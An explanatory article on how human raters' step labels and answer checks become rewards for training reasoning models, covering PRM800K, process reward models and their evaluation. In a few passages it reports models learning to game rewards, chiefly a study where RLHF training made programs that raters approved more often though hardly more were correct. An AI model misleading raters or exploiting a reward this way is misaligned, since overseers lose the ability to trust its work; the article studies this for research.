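# Human raters' judgements as a source of reward for correct reasoning in AI models

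## How a rater's mark becomes a reward

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train them further with rewards. The model writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check of the final answer. It can also come from raters, people paid or recruited by the developer, who read the model's reasoning and mark it as correct or incorrect. Training on these marks makes the model better at producing reasoning that raters accept, but people sometimes accept bad arguments, so the reasoning itself may not improve.

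*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study from OpenAI, includes a screenshot of a rating interface that shows a school algebra problem. The problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call that text a chain of thought. Here a model would call the numerator x, write the denominator as 3x − 7, set x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, and cross-multiply to get 5x = 6x − 14. The solution in the screenshot reaches this equation after five lines, and one more line, x = 14, finishes it. Each line is a step, the unit that a rater can mark separately.

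### Policy, reward and reward model

Reinforcement learning is the general name for training by reward, and the field calls the model in training the policy. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each thing the model might do next. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treat each line of a solution as one action: the policy reads the problem and the lines so far, then writes the next line. The reward R(x, y) is a number that depends on the problem x and the solution y. Training adjusts the policy, π, to make the average reward as large as possible:

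maximise over π: E[R(x, y)]

Here E stands for the average over many problems and over the solutions that π writes for them.

One common method samples a group of solutions to the same problem, scores them, and makes those above the group's average more probable and the others less. Uesato and colleagues used another method, expert iteration, in which the policy generated up to 96 solutions to a problem, a filter kept the good ones, and the policy was then trained to imitate those. The score is the only feedback in both methods, so training does not discourage a flaw in the reasoning that leaves the score unchanged.

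A reward model is a second model that learns to predict the score a rater or an answer check would give. Developers can use its predictions as the reward when they train the model that writes solutions. They can also use it without further training that model, through a method called best-of-N, in which they sample N solutions and keep the one with the highest predicted score. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) used only best-of-N in the conference version of *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They did not train their solution-writing model with reinforcement learning, so their results bear on how well raters' marks help to pick solutions, not on how a model changes when it is trained to earn those marks.

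### Checking the answer or marking the steps

Outcome supervision bases the score on the final answer alone. For the fraction problem, a program extracts the answer and compares it with 14. This check is easy to run and its result is hard to dispute, but it may reject a correct answer written in a form the program does not recognise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which combines exact matching with symbolic simplification and a reward for the right format. It also sets a sensible standard for any reward, which need not be perfect but must be reliable enough that optimising it improves performance on the real task. By that standard, answer checks have done very well. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that, within a year, these checks took language models from poor results to near-maximum scores on competitions such as AIME, which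 grade only the final answer.

Answer checks cannot tell a sound solution from a lucky one. Suppose the policy writes three solutions to the fraction problem. The first is the one above. The second expands 2(3x − 7) wrongly, gets 5x = 6x + 14, then loses a minus sign and concludes x = 14. The third forgets to double the 7, gets 5x = 6x − 7, and concludes x = 7. The answer check gives rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The first two rewards are above the group's average of 2/3, so training makes the second solution more probable, just as it does the first, even though the second reaches 14 only because two wrong steps cancel out. Uesato and colleagues use the term "trace error" for a right final answer reached with at least one wrong step.

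Trace errors can be very common on hard problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to 146 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models whose training rewarded final answers. The final answer was right for 117 of the problems (80.1%), but mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning sound for only 39.7% of the 146. The students worked from reference solutions and reviewed the work in three rounds. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 right answers, and the students found none of the 13 solutions sound. Typical faults included guessing a general rule from a few cases and assuming what was to be proved. Both models date from early 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. The students also judged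 a solution unsound if it had any logical gap, and more lenient raters would have reported a smaller difference between right answers and sound reasoning.

In process supervision, a rater reads the solution and gives each line a mark, called a step label, and the reward depends on these labels. One advantage is that the second solution above should now lose its reward. Step labels also give the reward model much more to learn from, because they identify the line that is wrong, while a wrong final answer after forty lines shows only that there is an error somewhere. Process supervision can also be used for tasks with no final answer to check, most clearly proofs, where the statement to be proved is known from the start and all the work is in the steps. Shao and colleagues point out that models trained with final-answer rewards still often wrote invalid proofs, and tended to accept invalid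 proofs when asked to check them.

How much process supervision helps in practice depends on the task. Uesato and colleagues compared it with outcome supervision on grade-school word problems. One model learned only from rewards for right final answers, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. Another learned by imitating solutions that people had written out line by line, which is process supervision without marks. The two gave wrong final answers about equally often, on 23.5% and 22.3% of problems. They differed more in trace error rate, the share of right answers with mistakes in the reasoning, which was 19.8% for the first and 11.4% for the second. These rates are rough, since the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters reported it and rises to 31.7% if one rater's report is enough. Raters' marks on individual steps added less than one might expect. When a reward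 model chose among the imitating model's solutions, the trace error rate was 3.5% if the reward model had learned from step labels and 4.4% if it had learned from answer checks.

Step labels made a clearer difference on harder problems. Lightman and colleagues used a set of competition-style problems called MATH and sampled 1,860 solutions to each. A reward model trained on step labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on answer checks and 69.6% for taking the most frequent answer. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but a smaller experiment on matched data also favoured step labels. The team graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so they showed that step labels help to find right answers, but not how many of the chosen solutions were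 valid line by line.

The same paper lists, among the advantages of process supervision, that it more directly rewards a "human-endorsed chain-of-thought". The phrase is exact, because the reward depends on whether humans endorse the reasoning.

### Correctness, verdict and stand-in

Raters cannot read everything a policy writes during training. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, 96 solutions to each of 7,118 training problems would total about 683,000 in a single pass, while the raters' marks covered 1,560 solutions after cleaning. A reward model has to score the rest, so the raters' marks reach the policy indirectly.

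In Shao and colleagues' proof-writing system, mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The team then used rewards to train a model called the verifier to predict those scores. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier earned 1 − |s′ − s|, so a prediction of 1 where the expert had given 0.5 earned half the full reward. A second model then wrote proofs and received the verifier's score as its reward. The team noticed that the verifier could predict the right low score for a bad proof while citing a flaw that the proof did not have, so experts also graded the verifier's criticisms, and another model learned to predict those grades. In the last two rounds of training, the team used only automatic labels for new proofs, which agreed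 well with experts' judgements in the team's own checks.

By this point the word "reward" covers several different things, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give them separate symbols. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general method of training on people's judgements.)

- R* is what the developer wants from the model, for example that a solution be correct.
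- R^human is the verdict of an individual rater, who usually works under a time limit.
- R^train is the number that the training procedure uses, most often the output of a reward model that learned from raters' verdicts.

In one of their experiments, on programming, R* was 1 if a program passed every test in the benchmark, on average 34 tests per problem. R^human was the verdict of a student who had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how the students worked and built a substitute. The students mostly tried two or three simple tests, so R^train was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the students quite well, correlating with their verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between the students' own verdicts and 0.49 for R*. But it was plainly a poor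 definition of a correct program. After the researchers trained the model on it, the students approved more of the model's programs, although hardly any more of them were correct.

The formula that training maximises includes R^train but not R* or R^human. The method depends on the hope that these will rise along with R^train, but training makes a solution with a high R^train more probable even if its R* is zero. This mismatch can arise in two ways. The reward model may predict the rater's judgement badly, which more labels or a larger reward model can help to fix. Or it may accurately predict the judgement of a rater who is wrong about the solution. More labels of the same kind don't help in that case, because the reward model learns raters' mistakes along with their good judgements.

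R* often depends on human judgement too. Wen and colleagues note that developers typically establish it by asking several experts who have no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. Checking the answer to the fraction problem doesn't require an expert, because anyone can compare it with 14. But there may be no reference answer for a line in the middle of an informal proof, and then the closest available substitute for R* is a more careful rater's judgement.

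### Marking the fraction problem

Lightman and colleagues asked raters to label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and reasonable, and a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. The neutral label is for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion.

| Line | What the rater has to check | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Call the numerator x | Nothing can be false here, since the line only gives a name | Positive |
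| The denominator is 3x − 7 | The wording of the problem: "7 less than 3 times the numerator" is not 7 − 3x | Positive |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | That the fraction is the right way up and equals the value given | Positive |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | That both sides were multiplied by 5 and by the denominator, which cannot be zero | Positive |
| 5x = 6x − 14 | That the 2 multiplies both terms in the bracket and the sign stays negative | Positive |
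| x = 14 | That the value follows from the line above and answers the question asked | Positive |

All six steps deserve their positive labels, but a rater could have given the same labels without checking any of the steps. The lines look like ordinary algebra in the usual order, and the screenshot gives the answer, 14, along with the problem, so the last line matches what the rater already expects. The fifth line gets the same label whether the rater multiplied out the bracket or only glanced at it, and the labels used to train a reward model don't distinguish between the two.

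The difference does no harm on this solution, but it decides the reward on the one with two sign slips, where the fifth line reads 5x = 6x + 14. A rater who multiplies out the bracket marks the line negative, and the solution loses its reward although its answer is right, which is what process supervision is for. A rater who glances at the line sees the same tidy algebra and the same 14 at the end, and marks it positive. In Wen and colleagues' terms, R* is then 0 and R^human is 1. If enough raters only glance, R^train will be high too, and the policy will learn to write more solutions like it. Few people who know school algebra would miss this slip for long, but a misapplied theorem on the third page of a proof is much easier to miss, and developers most need raters' marks for work of that kind, where no answer key exists. So it matters whether a positive label depends on the logic of the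 step, so that an invalid step would have received a different label, or only on the rater's impression of it.

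## What makes a reasoning step correct

The fifth line of the fraction solution, 5x = 6x − 14, deserves its positive label by any of four standards. It is true, it follows from the line above, a school pupil can see why it follows, and it brings the answer closer. Steps in good solutions usually meet all four standards, so the word "correct" can stand for any of them. When a step in a bad solution meets only some of them, the right label depends on which standard the developer asked the rater to apply.

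### Six properties

A step's conclusion is true if it holds in the situation the problem describes. In the fraction problem, the numerator x is 14, so 5x = 6x − 14 is true because both sides equal 70. The line 5x = 6x + 14 is false because the left side equals 70 and the right side equals 98.

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises, the statements it rests on, are true. A valid inference can have false premises. For example, x = 7 follows validly from the false line 5x = 6x − 7, so a rater who objects to x = 7 is actually objecting to an earlier line. A sound inference is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is also true. Logicians disagree about whether inferences are valid in some special cases, but not in school algebra.

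A valid step can skip any amount of reasoning. The wording of the fraction problem determines the numerator, so a solution consisting only of "x = 14" is both valid and sound. By the same standard, a proof could list the axioms and then state the theorem. Nobody would accept such a proof, because a proof also has to let a reader see that the conclusion follows. This further property is adequate justification, and unlike validity, it depends on the reader. Going straight from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to x = 14 is fine for an engineer but too quick for many twelve-year-olds.

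The remaining properties concern where a step leads. A step makes progress if it brings the solution closer to the answer. It is recoverable if the solver can still reach the right answer without undoing the step. Doubling both sides of 5x = 6x − 14 gives 10x = 12x − 28, which makes no progress but is recoverable, because x = 14 still follows.

### The instructions to raters

The raters for *Let's Verify Step by Step* had to judge several of these properties at once. Under the labelling rule in the paper's appendix, a neutral step is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and it contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress, and every other step is negative. The main text describes neutral more loosely, as the label for ambiguous steps. It allows a subtly misleading step to be neutral, but it is hard to see how a rater could call such a step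 appropriate, as the appendix requires.

OpenAI released the full instructions with the data. They call a step "correct" if nothing it states is wrong, which is a test of truth. They test validity less directly, by requiring that the step fit the steps before it and banning non sequiturs. The step should also be justified well enough that a rater can verify it in no more than about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if rusty in that area of mathematics. Raters could use a calculator or look up a well-known theorem, but if they felt they needed pencil and paper, they were to mark the step negative because the model had not explained it well enough. The same −1 label can therefore mean that a step is false, off the point, or true and valid but laborious to check.

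A step could count as progress and be rated positive even if it turned out to lead in the wrong direction, as long as a clever person might reasonably have tried it. A typical neutral step only restates the problem. In one example from the released data, the problem is to find the largest integer that divides both 20! and 200,000, and in the neutral step the writer only states the aim of finding it.

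Uesato and colleagues gave their raters a narrower task. Each rater saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. A step has a major mistake if the information in it is incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. Under this definition, a step doesn't have to follow from the previous one or come with a justification, and a useless but harmless step counts as correct.

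Studies can also define the same three labels differently. In *PSPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), raters labelled the steps of models' solutions to tasks that combine reading with numbers. A positive step had to be accurate, interpret the task correctly and contribute to the right answer. A correct step that didn't help was neutral, but a step irrelevant to the question was negative even if it was true. Two careful raters could easily disagree over whether a true remark is unhelpful or irrelevant.

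Developers also decide later how to score neutral labels. Li and colleagues used the predicted probability of a positive label as the reward for a step, so a valid but useless step gets a low reward. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the scoring method that worked best counted neutral steps as positive, so in effect a step didn't have to make progress to count as good.

### Labels from sampled continuations

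Raters are expensive, and where a problem has a reference answer, developers can label steps without them. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they had a model, the completer, finish the solution N times from that step onwards. If the completer's answers are a₁, …, a_N and the reference answer is a*, the label is the share of answers that match:

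y(step) = (number of answers aⱼ equal to a*) / N

The soft label for a step is the share of continuations from it that reach a*. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches a* and 0 otherwise. *Math-Shepherd* sampled eight continuations per step and trained on hard labels, mainly for convenience. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the soft label, so two successes in three continuations give 0.67. They held that a partial solution should count as correct as long as any continuation from it succeeds. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still describes the two labels as the common strategies.

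The formula measures only recoverability, and only for one particular completer. Suppose the completer starts from the false line 5x = 6x + 14. Careful algebra from there gives −14, but if one continuation in eight loses the minus sign and reaches the correct answer, 14, the soft label is 1/8 and the hard label is 1. The true line, 5x = 6x − 14, also gets a hard label of 1. A good completer might also correct the error, which would raise the false line's soft label. A valid step in a hard problem, however, gets 0 if the completer is too weak to finish from there.

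Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their definition introduces some noise, but found it useful for training anyway. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a process reward model is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct, whereas continuations estimate the chance of future success. In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts future success is called a value model, so training a process reward model on labels from continuations mixes the two aims.

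### Five test cases

Some awkward steps are correct under one definition and incorrect under another. Four of them come from variants of the fraction problem: the useless doubling, the bare answer with no derivation, and the two sign slips that cancel out.

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a model reaching the right answer through a false step. The model had to work out how many masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. It correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and concluded that he uses 12 masks every 2 days, which is the correct answer. The model had learned from rewards for final answers. The researchers chose this example because it was especially bad, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

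In the table, each line of algebra depends on the line named with it, and the bare answer depends on the wording of the problem. The rows for raters' labels show the label the instructions require.

| Definition | 10x = 12x − 28, from 5x = 6x − 14 | x = 14, with no other line | 5x = 6x + 14, from 5x = 2(3x − 7) | x = 14, from 5x = 6x + 14 | "2 days in a day", so 12 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
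| True conclusion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Valid inference | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sound inference | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adequate justification | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Progress | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recoverability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Label in *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Neutral | Negative | Negative | None, since labelling has stopped | Negative |
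| Label in Uesato and colleagues | Correct | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Hard label from continuations | 1 | 1 | 1 if any continuation slips back to 14, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |

The answer 14, given without any working, is easy to check by substitution, since 14/(3 × 14 − 7) is 14/35, or 2/5. But the check doesn't test any reasoning, because none is shown. Under OpenAI's instructions, raters would mark the line negative, because a final answer had to follow clearly from the earlier reasoning. Under Uesato and colleagues' definition, the line has no major mistake, because it is true and doesn't need to be undone.

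The mask step is valid because 12 masks every 2 days follows from 6 masks a day, and adding an absurd remark to the premises doesn't change that. The step is unsound because the remark is false. A lenient rater might take the remark for clumsy wording and accept the step because the multiplication is correct, but Uesato and colleagues classed the reasoning as incorrect.

Truth and recoverability agree on all five steps, but they are different properties. A solution to the fraction problem could include the false statement that 35 is a prime number, never use it, and still reach the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues' rule would treat the statement as a major mistake because it is incorrect. A completer would probably ignore it and reach 14, so the step would get a high label.

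### Errors that no single step contains

Some solutions are wrong because the solver left something out. To solve x² + x = 0, a solver might rewrite it as x(x + 1) = 0, note that dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0 if x is not 0, and answer x = −1. The lines before the answer are true and follow from each other, but the solver never went back to check the case x = 0, which is also a solution.

For this same equation, OpenAI's instructions told raters to accept the first two lines and mark the answer negative, because the solution is incomplete. Raters were to treat proofs the same way, marking a closing "QED" negative if the proof had skipped a case. The rule is workable because the last line is where the writer claims to have finished. But it can put the negative label on a line that contains only "QED", even though the proof needs fixing several lines earlier.

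A solver who misreads a problem can reach a wrong answer through correct algebra. Suppose the solver finds x = 14, calculates that the denominator is 3 × 14 − 7 = 35, and gives 35 as the answer. The algebra is right, but the problem asked for the numerator. A rater who checks each line against the one above will find no error before the final answer, and will notice that the answer is wrong only by rereading the problem.

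Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, test reward models on a more detailed list of faults, several of which involve more than one step. They define a contradiction as a conflict between two steps, so each step may look acceptable by itself. A missing prerequisite is a condition that the argument needs but lacks. Circular reasoning loops back to an earlier step. The list also includes redundancy, so a reward model would lose marks for treating a redundant step such as 10x = 12x − 28 as perfectly good, although Song and colleagues say that redundant steps do not affect correctness.

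When a fault spreads over several lines, it is hard to say which later steps are still correct. Most labelling schemes avoid this problem by stopping at the first error, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* did in its main phase of labelling. The paper gives two reasons. Stopping there keeps the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because both methods then show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only the mistake's location. It also keeps the amount of labelling work similar, because a rater with no answer to check against has to look for the first mistake anyway to judge whether a solution is correct.

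Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the same convention for automatic labelling. Under this convention, a step's label applies to the whole solution so far rather than to the individual step. In the solution that reaches x = 7, for example, the last line follows from 5x = 6x − 7 but is still labelled "incorrect".

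Luo and colleagues found a more efficient way to locate the first error in a solution. They sampled continuations from the midpoint, searched the second half if any continuation reached the correct answer and the first half if none did, and repeated this on the chosen half. In their illustration, three rounds locate an error at step 7. They state that the method assumes no false positives or negatives. In practice, if even one continuation from an incorrect line happens to reach the correct answer, the search labels that line "correct" and moves past the error.

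### Tracking and matching

Suppose that a developer settles on validity as the property that matters. Raters' acceptance tracks validity if both of these conditionals hold:

- If the step were invalid, raters would reject it.
- If the step were valid, raters would accept it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar pair of conditions in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) to say when a true belief amounts to knowledge: the person would not hold the belief if it were false, and would hold it if it were true. He added that the person must use the same method in the imagined case as in the real one. The same proviso makes sense for raters. A rater who glanced at a line and missed an error is not excused because they would have caught it by working the line out on paper.

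The first conditional is hard to interpret in mathematics. The line 5x = 6x − 14 necessarily follows from 5x = 2(3x − 7), so it is unclear what "if the step were invalid" could mean. The sensible reading is that if the model had instead written a step that did not follow, such as 5x = 6x + 14, the rater would have rejected it. On this reading, tracking is relative to a range of possible errors. For example, a rater may catch every dropped sign but fail to notice that a theorem's conditions don't quite hold.

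Matching is a weaker relation. A rater's labels match validity on a set of steps if the rater accepted the valid steps and rejected the invalid ones. On the correct fraction solution, a rater who accepts every line after a glance matches validity as well as one who works each line out.

A large sample doesn't remove the difficulty, because agreement also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect steps. About 73% of the steps in OpenAI's labelled data are correct, so someone who marked every step correct without reading it would agree with that share of the labels while catching no errors. OpenAI also gave raters the final answers, to help them sort out their own misunderstandings. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions end correctly, so a rater who looked hard for mistakes when the answer was wrong, and otherwise accepted everything, could match the labels much more often. That rater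 would still accept both sign errors in the solution that reaches the correct answer of 14.

Ratings can also fail to track validity when raters follow their instructions without error. Under OpenAI's rules, raters must mark a valid step negative if it takes two minutes with pencil and paper. Uesato and colleagues' rule can lead raters to accept an invalid step. Suppose a solution sets up 5x = 2(3x − 7) and continues, "2 × 7 = 14, so x = 14". The multiplication and the value of x are both right, and there is nothing to undo, so a rater who applies the definition literally finds no major mistake. But the inference is invalid because the value of x doesn't follow from the multiplication.

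## Reward models trained on raters' step labels

A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict the label a rater would give a step, without being given the rater's reason. What it learns therefore depends on which solutions the raters read and what they noticed in them.

### From step labels to a solution score

A PRM is usually a language model with extra training on labelled solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI started from GPT-4 and trained it to predict "positive", "neutral" or "negative" at the end of each step. If x is the problem, s₁, s₂ and so on are the steps, and yₜ is the rater's label for step t, training minimises

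loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, s₁, …, sₜ)

Here p is the probability that the PRM gives to the label the rater chose, and the sum runs over the labelled steps. If a rater marked a step negative, that step adds 0.11 to the loss when the PRM gave "negative" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when the PRM gave it 0.1. The loss also goes up if the PRM flags a sign error that the rater missed.

The finished PRM gives a probability for every step, but best-of-N needs a single number for each solution. One common method multiplies the probabilities that each step is acceptable. Because the raters stopped at the first negative label, the PRM in effect learns the chance that a step passes given that all the earlier ones passed, so the product is the chance that the whole solution passes. The other common method takes the lowest probability, on the view that an argument is only as good as its weakest step.

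| Solution | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Twenty steps at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Both methods rank a solution with ten steps that are each fairly likely to be correct above one with nine steps that are very likely to be correct and one that has an even chance. Only the product ranks the twenty-step solution last, although no single step in it looks doubtful. The product therefore slightly favours short solutions. This hardly mattered in OpenAI's tests, where choosing solutions by the product gave right answers to 78.2% of the problems and choosing by the minimum gave 77.6%.

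The choice of how to combine step scores matters more when the labels come from sampled continuations. Each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, so it already takes the earlier steps into account. Multiplying the scores would count the same uncertainty several times. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations. The product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from raters or from a model acting as judge.

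### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

OpenAI published its step labels as a dataset called PRM800K. The raters produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After the team removed quality-control items and steps that raters could not finish, about 800,000 labels remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

In the first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, raters compared several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow because raters spent much of their time on solutions with long runs of reasonable remarks that barely advanced the argument. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and raters worked through each one until they reached a step they rated negative.

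The team chose solutions that the current PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, because a PRM learns little from an obvious blunder. The team called these convincing wrong-answer solutions, and the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. The second phase had ten rounds, and the team retrained the PRM on all the new labels between rounds. In a smaller experiment that used a large PRM in place of the raters, the team estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

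Raters saw the final answer but no reference solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one method. To join the project, raters had to label 30 test problems and agree at least 75% of the time with the researchers, who had already marked the steps that someone could reasonably call incorrect. The team then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round, removed raters whose work had worsened too much, and used common mistakes for teaching.

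Nearly every solution in the second phase had a wrong answer, so raters had to find the error but rarely had to decide whether there was one. The selection method left out most trace errors, which only a careful reading can catch.

### What the 2022 experiments measured

Uesato and colleagues had far fewer labels (9,856), but they did use them to train a policy. At each step of a solution, the policy proposed 96 possible next steps, and the PRM scored them. The highest-scoring one was added to the solution, and this repeated until the policy gave an answer. The policy then learned to imitate the resulting solutions.

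The policy trained with the PRM had a trace error rate of 3.8%, compared with 19.8% for a policy trained only with rewards for right final answers. This gap may not be due to step labels alone, because the two systems also differed in other ways. The first started by imitating solutions written by people, and it used the PRM again to choose among its finished solutions. The second started with five worked examples in its prompt and chose by majority vote. The table includes intermediate systems, which help to separate these effects. In the table, ORM stands for outcome reward model, which learns only from whether final answers are right.

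| Starting point | Reward in training | How the system chose a solution | Trace error | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right final answer | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Five examples | Right final answer | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Five examples | ORM score | ORM | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Imitating people | Right final answer | Majority vote | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Imitating people | Right final answer | ORM | 3.7% | 14.2% |
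| Imitating people | ORM score | ORM | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitating people | PRM score | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The last three systems have almost the same trace error rate, and only one of them used raters' step labels. Each rate comes from 200 solutions, so the gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution. Most of the improvement evidently came from imitating human solutions and from using some reward model to choose among the results. The final-answer error rates with the ORM and the PRM were also about equal, at 12.7% and 12.9%.

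An ORM can replace a PRM here because it learned to predict something close to the raters' step labels. Its training labels marked every step in a solution with a wrong final answer as incorrect, including the good steps before the mistake. Yet its predictions agreed with the raters' step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally and checking the solution against it. They warn that the result may be specific to this kind of mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right number.

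The ORM's agreement with the raters gives their labels some outside support, because the ORM learned from final answers, not ratings. The low trace error rates add little, because raters measured those too. The raters who marked the final solutions came from the same pool as those who had labelled the training data. If they all tended to overlook one kind of mistake, the PRM would learn to overlook it, the policy could make it without penalty, and the measured trace error would stay low. Raters also marked errors that weren't there. In one of the five randomly chosen trace errors that the paper prints, the rater had objected to a blank line before the answer, and the researchers consider the solution correct.

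Final answers don't depend on raters' opinions, so they could provide a better test of the labels. When the PRM chose among the imitating model's solutions, 14.1% of the answers were wrong, compared with 22.3% under majority vote. But the team had so few labels that it built the PRM by training the ORM further, and choosing with the ORM alone had already reduced the error rate to 14.8%. The step labels therefore account for at most the remaining 0.7 points. They did not help on unfamiliar problems. On a set of pre-algebra questions, 67.7% of the answers chosen with the PRM were wrong, compared with 65.4% of those chosen with the ORM.

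### An independent check on the labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* provides the missing check, because it trained the PRM on raters' labels but scored the PRM's choices automatically against the answer key. On the MATH problems, the PRM picked right answers more often than the ORM or majority vote did, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. It would have done no better than chance if the labels had recorded only what raters found agreeable and this had been unrelated to correctness.

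One of the paper's examples shows that such a PRM can pick out a correct answer that very few solutions reach. The problem is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, and the model that wrote the solutions got it right about once in a thousand attempts. At that rate, only about two of the 1,860 solutions would be correct, too few to win a vote. The PRM gave its highest score to a solution with the correct answer, −√3. The team chose this example because it was impressive, so it doesn't show how often the PRM succeeds on such problems.

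The MATH problems had been online for some time, and GPT-4's training data might have included some of them. The team therefore also used exams released after it had assembled that data. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school pupils take in university-level subjects, and the AMC mathematics competitions. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
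|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although its labels covered only mathematics. Some of its leads were small, such as two questions over majority vote on AP Physics. Its overall lead of 9.1 points over the ORM is less likely to be due to chance, and suggests that the PRM learned something about reasoning that carries over to new problems.

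These results seem to conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues, who found little difference in final answers between the two kinds of supervision. The OpenAI team attributes this to scale. In its own smaller experiments, a few step labels did about as well as many answer checks, and step labels pulled ahead as their number grew. The large PRM supplied the labels in those experiments because human labels cost too much. The team also had the large PRM judge whole solutions. An ORM trained on these judgements did better than one trained on answer checks, probably because the large PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

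So raters' labels can carry information about correctness. Some of that information may have come from the answer key, which raters could use to tell when to keep looking for an error. Raters who judge a proof without a key may do worse. A PRM trained on raters' labels can still accept wrong steps.

The paper gives an example of a faulty step that the PRM accepted. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob moves a random ball back. The problem asks for the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution has the correct total of 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes, but it includes only five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour, which gives 5/30, or 1/6. After Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she chose and can return either one, so ten outcomes work and the answer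 is 1/3. A human reader might well accept the step too, because one way per colour seems right until one pictures the balls in Bob's bag.

### Testing PRMs on the steps themselves

For several years, researchers mostly judged PRMs by best-of-N, which tests the steps only through the answers they lead to. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests PRMs more directly. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve models wrote for school, competition and Olympiad problems. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one, and a PRM has to find the same step.

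Even these experts hesitated so much when they were unsure how to solve a problem that the team gave them reference solutions. At least three experts read each solution, and the team brought in up to two more until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three out of five experts agreed. These may include the hardest ones to judge, so the benchmark probably makes checking steps look easier than it is.

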